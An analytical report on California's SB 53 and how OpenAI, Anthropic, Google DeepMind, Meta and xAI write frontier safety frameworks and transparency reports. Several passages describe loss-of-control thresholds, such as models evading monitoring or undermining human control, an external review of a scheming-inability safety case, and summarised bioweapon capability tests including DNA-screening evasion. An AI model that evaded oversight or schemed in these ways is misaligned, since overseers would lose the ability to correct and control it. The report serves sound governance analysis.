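OpenAI's framework sorts the risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last category includes the crimes on the Act's list. The framework describes tiers of capability for every category except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but its criteria for accepting a risk include no numerical probability.

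These categories do not match the Act exactly. OpenAI's cyber category includes help for human attackers, and its manipulation category includes election interference. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under a European code of practice, which probably explains some of the extra breadth. Its restatement of the California definition, however, mentions more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. Because the figure is given as one example of severe harm, the omission does not necessarily narrow what OpenAI assesses, but a reader could easily misunderstand the Act's threshold.

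Anthropic's compliance framework, as announced in December 2025, covered cyber offence, the same four types of weapon, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also listed harmful manipulation.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell from capability thresholds how much harm a developer is prepared to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for listing "widespread economic damage" as an outcome to prevent without specifying how much damage or how many victims. It recommended stating the tolerable risk as a probability and a severity, separately from the capability thresholds.

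Outside reviewers had a similar problem with Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. An incident that killed 60 people could meet the Act's threshold but not the reviewers'.

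### Whether the definition is too narrow

The committee's own analysis contains much of the case for a broader definition. Its staff described how a few models could become so widely used in healthcare and finance that one flaw would disrupt many institutions at once. They also discussed job losses, the erosion of democracy and the use of AI to suppress dissent. The Act's definition leaves out nearly all the harms that had already happened. The staff noted that deepfakes, bias and displacement of workers were having real effects, whereas mass harm from malicious use or loss of control was less established.

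The definition is also poorly suited to gradual harm. If a model gave millions of patients slightly wrong medical advice and 500 of them died over a year, the death toll would be ten times the threshold, but the deaths would not result from a single incident or involve any of the conduct the definition lists.

Luskin calls the threshold arbitrary, ambiguous and too high, particularly for whistleblowers. Their protection can depend on a nearly identical definition in the Labor Code, and she is right that an employee may struggle to judge whether a danger could kill 51 people or only 40. But the problem is smaller than she suggests, because the Act also protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to report a violation of its disclosure rules, even if they cannot point to a catastrophic risk.

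In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Senator Wiener defends SB 53's scope by saying he never meant it to address every risk from AI. Other bills deal with discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the Working Group's finding that evidence for risks he did choose, from weapons and loss of control, had grown even between March and June 2025. The advocacy group thinks the Act is far too weak for a national law, but its objections concern verification, standards and emergency powers rather than the range of risks.

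Other proposals are similarly narrow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that New York dropped an earlier threshold of 100 casualties for safety incidents and adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for stronger regulation, limits developers' obligations to four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Anthropic would have to comply with such rules, so it has an interest in keeping the list short.

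Wiener's argument is convincing for discrimination and job losses, which require different tests and experts. It is much less convincing for human-directed cyberattacks and linked frauds, which can do the same kind of damage as the events the Act covers. The July draft included both, and the only reason the committee's staff gave for narrowing the bill was to address opponents' concerns. Putting human-directed cyberattacks back would add little work for OpenAI, which already assesses how much its models could help human hackers.

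## Writing the frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer has to apply the definition of catastrophic risk in a frontier AI framework, which it must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish," according to the statute's text in AGORA. If the developer commits in its framework to a particular test before every release, staff have to run that test every time. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked damage to its reputation.

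The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, a word that leaves the developer a lot of freedom. One of the ten is using third parties to assess risk. A developer that wrote "we do not use outside assessors, because they might leak our secrets" would arguably have described its approach, but one that left the subject out would not. The Act separately requires the transparency report to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which suggests that the extent can be zero, although a lawyer could argue that "using third parties" presupposes some use.

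This freedom gives developers a reason to be vague, because they can be fined for violating their own frameworks. A promise to have two outside laboratories test every model for biological risk is easy to check and to break, while a promise to seek outside input "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice leaves less room for vagueness, since companies that sign it must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

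### The ten required matters

The numbers below follow the statute.

1. Standards and best practices. The entry should name each standard and the step in the developer's process that follows it. A bare list of names is nearly empty, because a reader cannot tell what the developer would do differently without them. OpenAI comes close to this. It cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, but does not connect either to a particular practice.
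2. Capability thresholds. The reader needs to know which ability counts as dangerous, how the developer tests for it and what result would cross the line. The Act sets no threshold of its own. "We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities" describes an activity, not a threshold.
3. Mitigations. A good entry lets the reader predict roughly which safeguards will follow when a model crosses each threshold. Nobody can predict anything from "appropriate safeguards".
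4. Review before a model's deployment or extensive internal use. These are separate decisions, and a developer can easily describe the first and forget the second. The entry should identify who reviews the evidence, when they do it and whether they can stop the model from going further. The Act does not define "extensively", so it also helps to specify how much in-house use triggers a review.
5. Third parties. Useful details include who the assessors are, whether they work before or after release, how much access they get and whether they may publish what they find. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would be equally true of a company that never asked anyone.
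6. Updates. The developer should list the events that would make it revise the framework, and explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. "We will update this document as the science evolves" does neither.
7. Security of unreleased weights. The entry has to cover thieves inside the company as well as outside it, and it is most informative if it specifies how capable a thief the defences should stop. OpenAI lists encryption, access logs and a rule that several people must approve access, but gives no such target. An empty entry would merely promise "industry-leading security".
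8. Critical safety incidents. A reader should learn how staff would notice an incident, who decides whether it is reportable and how quickly. OpenAI describes the stages from detection to outside reporting but does not name the decision-maker. Google DeepMind has no separate section on incidents and mentions them mainly as something its monitoring can learn from.
9. Internal governance. This entry should assign powers to named roles. Google DeepMind's whole section is one short paragraph, which asserts that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. The GovAI researcher who wrote *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that it does not identify who can block a deployment, or explain what happens when internal teams disagree.
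10. Internal use. The Act specifically mentions the risk that a model will get around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. An adequate entry therefore explains which in-house uses the developer assesses, when it assesses them and how it would catch a model evading its monitors. A framework that discusses only customers and released products has not covered this matter at all.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

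Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Google DeepMind's document refers to the Act only through a footnote that links to Anthropic's announcement, so readers must infer that the document is Google DeepMind's framework for California.

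Anthropic also has an older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and the table separates the two where they differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI research and misalignment; harmful manipulation |
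| Thresholds | A tiered system; the voluntary policy has its own thresholds | Three tiers in every category except manipulation | "Critical" levels for severe harm, with lower "tracked" levels in two categories |
| When a model crosses one | Voluntary policy: fixed safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, looser commitments elsewhere | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable | A risk assessment and internal approval; at critical levels, also a written safety case and a recommended level of security |
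| Internal use | Voluntary policy: risk reports cover in-house models that add significant risk beyond the public ones | Covered "in some cases" | Covered for high-risk uses, but only for AI research and misalignment |
| Outside assessors | Voluntary policy: outside review in defined circumstances | Optional | "Where required or appropriate" |

The categories look alike partly because all three companies also face European rules. Harmful manipulation, for instance, comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rather than from the Act. Companies that sign the code must assess that risk along with the other three, but a developer that removed manipulation from its framework would probably still comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, also draws primarily on the European code.

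OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release works better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm.

#### What the thresholds say

Suppose a new model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon.

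Under OpenAI's framework, the model reaches the second of three biological tiers, which covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (relative to the tools available in 2021) to novices who want to "create known biological or chemical threats". (The third tier covers helping an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a biological threat from start to finish without human help.) OpenAI then assesses the risk that would remain after safeguards and does not deploy the model if that risk is too high. But the framework does not assign particular safeguards to the tier, so an outsider cannot predict which ones the model will get.

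Google DeepMind's critical level applies if the model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". If the harm would be "significant but not severe", only the tracked level applies. The GovAI researcher notes that the framework does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm, so an outsider could agree with Google about the model's capabilities and still not know which level it has reached.

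Anthropic's voluntary policy gives the most definite answer. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. At either threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections, whatever its competitors do. These protections include automated filters, access limits and security controls. Because this promise is in the voluntary policy, it could be enforced under the Act only if it also appears in the compliance framework.

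Thresholds for autonomous models are harder to test. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth is lower. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. OpenAI similarly treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule that out. This caution makes a weak test less likely to miss a dangerous model. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on how much evidence the company's own staff need to rule something out.

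#### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

Google DeepMind has the most detailed procedure. After an early alert, staff assess how close the model is to a critical level and prepare a response. Once the model reaches that level, they write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the safety case before the model is released externally.

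The procedure has two large exceptions. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and it may count a release as adding little risk if an equally capable public model has few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same objection to several companies that measure risk relative to their competitors.

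Anthropic made its policy more conditional in February 2026. Williams and Freund report that the policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable, and that some earlier commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes the release of a dangerous model more likely. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

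#### Internal use and outside assessors

OpenAI's framework is narrower than the Act on internal use. The Act covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, "including" the risk of a model getting around oversight, while OpenAI covers internal models only in some cases and only for that risk. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would seem to fall outside OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind addresses that danger but concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough. It applies its full process to internal uses such as automating AI research or building internal security systems.

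Anthropic's voluntary policy makes the most specific commitments on outside assessors. Williams and Freund describe a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. An independent reviewer must also examine a risk report, but only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. In April 2026, Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

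### Why some companies have two documents

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI (2026) similarly calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and describes the new document as applying the relevant parts to legal requirements. Neither company mentions legal risk, but the Act obliges a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, so an ambitious promise is safer in a document that the developer does not designate as that framework.

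Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework can mislead readers about which risks a company assesses. In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy. Someone who read only that policy might conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing these risks, but its compliance framework covers all three. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's older framework concentrates on three risk categories after OpenAI downgraded or excluded others. OpenAI's compliance document has four, and OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

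It can also be unclear which promises are binding. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. If OpenAI were accused of breaking its framework by departing from that appendix, a lawyer could argue that the compliance document had incorporated the appendix, and OpenAI could answer that it was only background reading. The Act still applies to a purely voluntary policy, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk.

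The GovAI researcher considers the separate documents unnecessary, and a single one is easier to follow. But with only one document, a cautious legal department might delete whatever the law does not require. Google DeepMind's thin governance section does little to recommend the approach.

### Revising a framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no changes. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material". Removing a risk category clearly counts, unlike correcting a typing error, but developers must judge for themselves whether rewording a threshold is material.

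The 30 days allowed for publishing a change can leave the public reading an outdated framework. Suppose a developer loosens a threshold on 1 March and releases a model under the looser threshold on 10 March. It has until 31 March to publish the change. A lawyer could argue that the old threshold binds the developer until it publishes the new one, but the Act does not settle the point.

The Act also does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework. Anthropic accurately wrote that the law stops companies from "quietly" abandoning their safety practices, but they can still abandon them if they publish a reason.

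#### Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, recommended Security Level 2 for models that crossed its misuse thresholds. The level comes from a scale in which the research organisation RAND ranks defences for model weights by the kind of attacker they should stop.

Version 3.1 replaced this with "Security Level 2+". The new level keeps the old one as a baseline and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These defences include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated teams to look for insider threats, and exercises that simulate a sophisticated attack.

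The changelog gives the purpose of the change as "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats", but not why the old level was no longer enough. One possible reason, from the GovAI researcher, is that companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. The framework does explain why the level is no higher for cyber capabilities. Automated defences could limit the damage from a theft, so Google judges that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

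The same revision introduced the tracked levels. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in an update to its announcement of version 3.0 that these levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. This reason does fit the change, because the earlier thresholds led to mitigations mainly when a model approached severe harm.

Anthropic explained a smaller change to its voluntary policy more fully. Version 3.0 had set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI advancing twice as fast. Version 3.1, published on 2 April 2026, specified that the threshold refers to the overall rate of progress. Anthropic's note described the old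 wording, the ambiguity and the fix, which is roughly what a reader needs from a justification under the Act.

Anyone citing one of these documents should check its version. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its voluntary policy on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months.

### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed assessment. In it, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

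Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, their totals would be 45% and 40%, but the ceiling would be 70%. The actual ceiling was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it just by matching the best competitor on each criterion.

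The researchers acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, that the scores measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark is also much more demanding than the Act, which requires only a description of the developer's approach, so a low score is not evidence of a violation. The study predates all three frameworks compared above.

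The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its new framework. Seven experts graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. The experts chose their own weights and the institute published only averages, so the grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Both assessments place Anthropic ahead, but they use different standards, so the B- does not show that Anthropic's framework has improved since SaferAI scored it 34%.

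The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both find governance to be a weakness. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. In the SaferAI study, governance had the largest gap between the median, 20%, and the peer ceiling, 75%. This gap is also probably the easiest to close, since a company can write down who has the power to stop a release without waiting for advances in model testing.

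## Deciding when a release calls for a new report

A large developer's framework applies to all its frontier models, but a transparency report covers a particular model. Under section 22757.12(c), a frontier developer must publish this report before or at the same time as it deploys a "new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". There is no grace period, so a report published even two days after customers get access is late.

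The Act defines "deploy" but not "new" or "substantially modified". Instead, section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to need a report. A smaller frontier developer must apply the same terms, but it has no framework and does not have to disclose how it applies them.

Every new frontier model needs a report, but a modified one needs a report only if the change is substantial. No one has to explain what makes a model "new", so a developer that wanted to avoid publishing a report could call a new model an update. Google DeepMind defines two versions as the same model if most of their basic abilities come from the same original round of training, so under its definition a model trained from scratch is new even if it keeps an old name.

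### What counts as deployment

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", according to the statute's text in AGORA. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also summarises the trigger as making a model "available to a third party". Letting customers send questions to a model over the internet counts, as does publishing its weights. The definition sets no minimum number of users, and the release need not be public or paid, so giving one outside company access is enough.

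The exception covers access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without it, a developer would have to publish its report before outside evaluators could run the tests that the report summarises. It applies to a laboratory that tests whether a model has dangerous knowledge of biology, and to a contractor who rates the model's answers to help train it. It does not apply to a software company that uses the model to build its own product, because the company's primary purpose is to develop that product rather than the model.

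The exception is harder to apply when access serves more than one purpose. Suppose a bank gets early access, uses the model to answer its customers' questions and sends the developer a list of errors every month. The bank is mainly running its business, but the developer could claim that it gave access to get the feedback. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts. If the developer's stated purpose decided the matter, the developer could exempt almost any release by asking for comments, so what the bank does with the model is a better guide. The exception is not limited to safety evaluations, so it would more plausibly cover a bank that tried the model for two weeks to decide whether to buy it.

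Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* raises the same problem on a larger scale. It describes "controlled deployments", in which Meta gives a model to a limited percentage of a product's users before releasing it widely, for instance to compare two versions. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in areas of catastrophic risk, Meta does a preliminary assessment first. But Meta publishes its full report only with the wider release.

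A test on 1% of a product's billion users would reach ten million people, most of whom would just be using the product. Meta could argue that its own main purpose was evaluation. If a court disagreed and the model was new or substantially modified, the report would be late unless Meta had already published a separate one.

The Act does not define "third party" either. If a laboratory gives a model to another company with the same owner, lawyers could disagree about whether the laboratory has deployed the model. The Act counts affiliates' revenue together but does not specify whether affiliates are third parties to each other.

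### How developers decide that a model has changed

A developer could measure a change to a model by the added compute, the gain in capability or the difference in risk, and the choice of measure can determine whether the public gets a report.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, an increase of 5%. The model's score on a test of laboratory work with viruses rises from 40% to 65%. This small increase in compute brings a large gain in capability, but the developer could argue that the risk has hardly changed because both scores are below its 80% threshold for concern.

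Three developers' frameworks combine these measures differently:

| Developer | What makes a change large enough | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", but only if they could also undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks | The last version to undergo a full assessment of dangerous capabilities |
| Meta | A "substantial increase in computing resources", the crossing of a risk threshold, or changes that "materially increase capabilities" in risk areas | For compute, the last version with a published report |
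| OpenAI | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the model's risks | For a separate six-monthly check, the last update to the model's report |

Both of Google DeepMind's conditions must hold. Staff look at a version's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general tests. They may also run shortened tests for dangerous capabilities. In the virus example, Google could accept that the model had improved a great deal and still conclude that it had not been substantially modified. That conclusion would depend on the company's view of its own safety argument, which outsiders cannot check. The GovAI researcher's criticism that the framework "relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability" is especially apt here.

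Meta has the broadest test, since any one of its conditions is enough. Of the three, only Meta makes added compute a trigger, though it gives no figure for "substantial". It also counts capabilities that come from new tools or from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks. The virus example would probably need a report under this test. However, Meta promises reports in these circumstances only "as appropriate", so it could still decide not to write one.

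OpenAI's test is based on risk, and its examples of relevant changes are further training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. But OpenAI limits this rule to models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and its framework has no equivalent for California. This may matter little for a model sold in both places. For a model that only American companies could use, the framework says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether the report needs changing.

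xAI (2025) declared in its December framework that the document complied with the Act, but gave no test for a substantial modification. That is hard to reconcile with section 22757.12(a)(6). The replacement that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June comes closer. It lists events that may lead to a small-scale evaluation, including the release of an updated model, and one purpose of the evaluation is to determine whether a report needs updating. It still does not explain what result would make an update necessary.

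Anthropic used the Act's phrase when it announced its compliance framework. It called for a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but its proposal, like the Act, did not define the phrase.

### Applying the rules to five releases

#### The same weights with a new system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. If a developer rewrites the prompt to make a chatbot's answers shorter, the weights stay the same and the model gains no dangerous ability. None of the published tests would require a report.

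Other changes to a prompt can matter more. A new prompt might tell the model how to use a tool for running code, and Meta's test takes new tools into account. Prompts can also be safeguards. xAI uses them to enforce its basic policy on refusing requests, so deleting a few lines could make its models more willing to help a criminal.

#### A version with further reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it produces a modified version of the model. Giving customers access to that version is a deployment, even if the developer replaces the old version without changing the name.

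Whether the modification is substantial depends on the training's effect and the developer's test. A little training to make the model more polite would not need a report. If the training doubled the model's success at breaking into practice computer networks, Meta's test would probably require one. Google DeepMind's test would require one only if the improvement cast doubt on its reasons for considering the model safe enough.

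#### A safeguard removed without any change to the weights

If a developer switches off a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, the public can get answers that the filter used to stop, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

Google DeepMind's test would not require a report, because the model's capabilities have not increased. Meta's tests probably would not require a new report either, but Meta also promises to update an existing report promptly if a change in circumstances "materially alters our previous risk assessment". OpenAI's rule would probably apply too, for models under the EU's AI Act.

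The Act itself is less helpful. A filter is usually a separate program, so the developer has not literally modified the model. A lawyer could respond that courts must interpret the Act liberally and that the old report's account of the risk may depend on the filter. The literal reading is stronger, because the Act defines a frontier model by its training and does not mention the software around it. The case for a new report would be much stronger if the developer had instead trained the model to stop refusing such questions, because that would have changed the weights.

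This leaves a serious gap, since developers often rely on filters to make a capable model safe enough to release.

#### A preview limited to partner companies

Anthropic divided access to its models this way in 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance, reports that the public could use Fable 5, whose automated classifiers redirect high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

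Those organisations are third parties, however carefully Anthropic chose them. If one of them used Mythos 5 for its own work, such as finding flaws in its own software, Anthropic had deployed the model and had to publish a report by the day that access began. If an organisation received access mainly to test what Mythos 5 could do, the exception applied. If an organisation tested the model first and later began using it for its own work, Anthropic would have to publish before that use began.

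The Act does not settle whether two products built on the same weights need separate reports. One report could probably cover both, but it would have to distinguish them. An assessment that relied on the public product's classifiers would be a poor guide to the risks of a version without them.

#### A model used only in-house

A developer that keeps a model to itself has not deployed it and owes no transparency report, however dangerous the model is. (A large developer must still send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use.)

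It can be hard to tell whether a developer has deployed a model when outsiders receive its output. Letting customers talk to the model directly is deployment. If staff use the model to draft replies to customers' emails, that is probably not deployment, because the customers get the text but no access to the model.

### Small updates and misleading labels

Many small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 10 percentage points on a test of dangerous capabilities as substantial, and each month releases an update that adds 4 points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to publish a new report, even though the model's score rises from 30% to 78% in a year. If it compares each update with the last version that had a report, the third update requires a new report because the gain has reached 12 points.

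The Act does not specify which earlier version a new one should be compared with. Google DeepMind uses the last version it fully assessed, which mostly solves the problem. But if Google fully assessed a version and decided that it needed no report, later comparisons would start from a version the public had never read about. Meta avoids this for compute by starting from the last published report, but it names no starting point for gains in capability.

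Regular reviews can also catch gradual change. OpenAI checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says these reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. A risk report could reveal a change that no single update had made obvious, but it would not excuse Anthropic from publishing a transparency report on time.

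The labels "preview", "beta" and "experimental" have no meaning under the Act. If a developer sells a "preview" to 200 companies in March for use in their businesses and publishes its report at the official launch in September, the report is six months late.

Developers' own categories can add to the confusion because they may not match the Act's. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. The Act's exception depends on the purpose of the access, not its scale. If the testers mainly used a new model for ordinary work, Google would still have to publish a report. But that report might contain little about catastrophic risk, because the Act requires summaries only of assessments the developer carried out under its framework.

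### Signs an outsider can look for

Outsiders cannot see a developer's internal comparisons between versions, but several kinds of public evidence can suggest that a report is missing or late:

- Partners often announce that they are using a model before its official launch. The transparency report must give the model's release date, so a reader can compare that date with the earliest evidence of outside use.
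- The terms of a preview can show its purpose. Payment, or permission to use the model in a finished product, suggests ordinary use. A fixed testing period and a duty to report results suggest evaluation.
- Release notes may advertise a large improvement in coding or biology when the developer has published no new report. The developer might have a good explanation, but it is reasonable to ask which part of its test the update failed to meet.
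- Researchers can put the same questions to a model every month and keep the results. A sudden jump under an unchanged name suggests an update, although new tools or a new system prompt could also be responsible.
- If a model starts answering dangerous questions that it used to refuse, the developer may have weakened a safeguard. Repeating the questions helps to rule out chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

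It also helps to keep old copies of the frameworks, because a developer can change its test for substantial modification as well as its model. Longterm Wiki lists a version of Anthropic's compliance framework dated March 2026, three months after the original. Automated tracking can miss a change to the test if it follows the wrong document. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' policy pages, detected an edit to OpenAI's framework page on 10 September and found only formatting changes. But the page it compared had eight sentences, while the framework itself is a separate document of about 20 pages.

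## Writing the transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) lists what a transparency report must contain. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts, and a large frontier developer must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. According to the statute's text in AGORA, a developer can publish this as part of "a larger document, including a system card or model card", so it does not need a separate report for California.

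### The seven basic items

The basic facts have little to do with danger. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue could supply them in a short paragraph: its website, a contact email address, the release date (3 March), the type of output (text), the languages (English and Spanish), the intended use (customer service) and a ban on illegal uses. It would not have to mention any safety tests or disclose that it had run none. A launch announcement could almost serve as such a report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, gives the release date and explains who can use each product.

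Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is far more detailed. As with version 5, Fable is the public product and Mythos is the less restricted one for vetted users. The table shows where the card gives each basic item.

| Required item | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | The address, on the cover |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | A link to a support page |
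| Release date | 1 September 2026, the date on the cover (Anthropic publishes each card alongside the release) |
| Supported languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language |
| Types of output | Text only |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; work by vetted users, such as life scientists, for Mythos |
| General restrictions on use | A link to the Usage Policy, and a description of what Fable's safeguards block |

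Two of these entries may not meet the Act's requirements. The report must contain "the languages supported", which, read literally, means a list. It must also contain the restrictions on use, but Anthropic keeps its prohibited uses in a separate policy that it can edit after the release.

### The four summaries in Anthropic's card

The card runs to more than 200 pages, and none of its headings matches the Act's four summaries. A reader has to assemble them:

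- Assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's framework. Anthropic describes its chemical, biological and autonomy tests in one chapter and its cyber tests in another.
- The results of those assessments. The scores accompany each test, and the executive summary gives the main judgements.
- The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A short statement covers outside testing in general, and the sections on particular tests name the organisations.
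- Other steps taken to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model. These include automated filters, rewards for people who find flaws in the safeguards, and security controls against theft of the weights.

The contents list has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, although the Act's definition of catastrophic risk and Anthropic's compliance framework include both. A developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so the omission is not necessarily a violation. The contents list does not show whether Anthropic made no such assessments for this model or reported them under another heading.

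#### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new one. The main tests with published results were:

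| Test | Design | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from biologists; two chemists rated it like a knowledgeable expert (3), a third gave it 0 | 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert |
| Planning exercise | Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, have 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | Specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure | Specialist teams using the same model |
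| Long virology tasks | The model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple-choice questions that include images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA screening evasion | The model designs DNA fragments that could form a virus and pass suppliers' safety checks | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens for "low concern" |

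Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the executive summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed results it writes only that they "may cross" the threshold. The difference has little practical effect because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards either way. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

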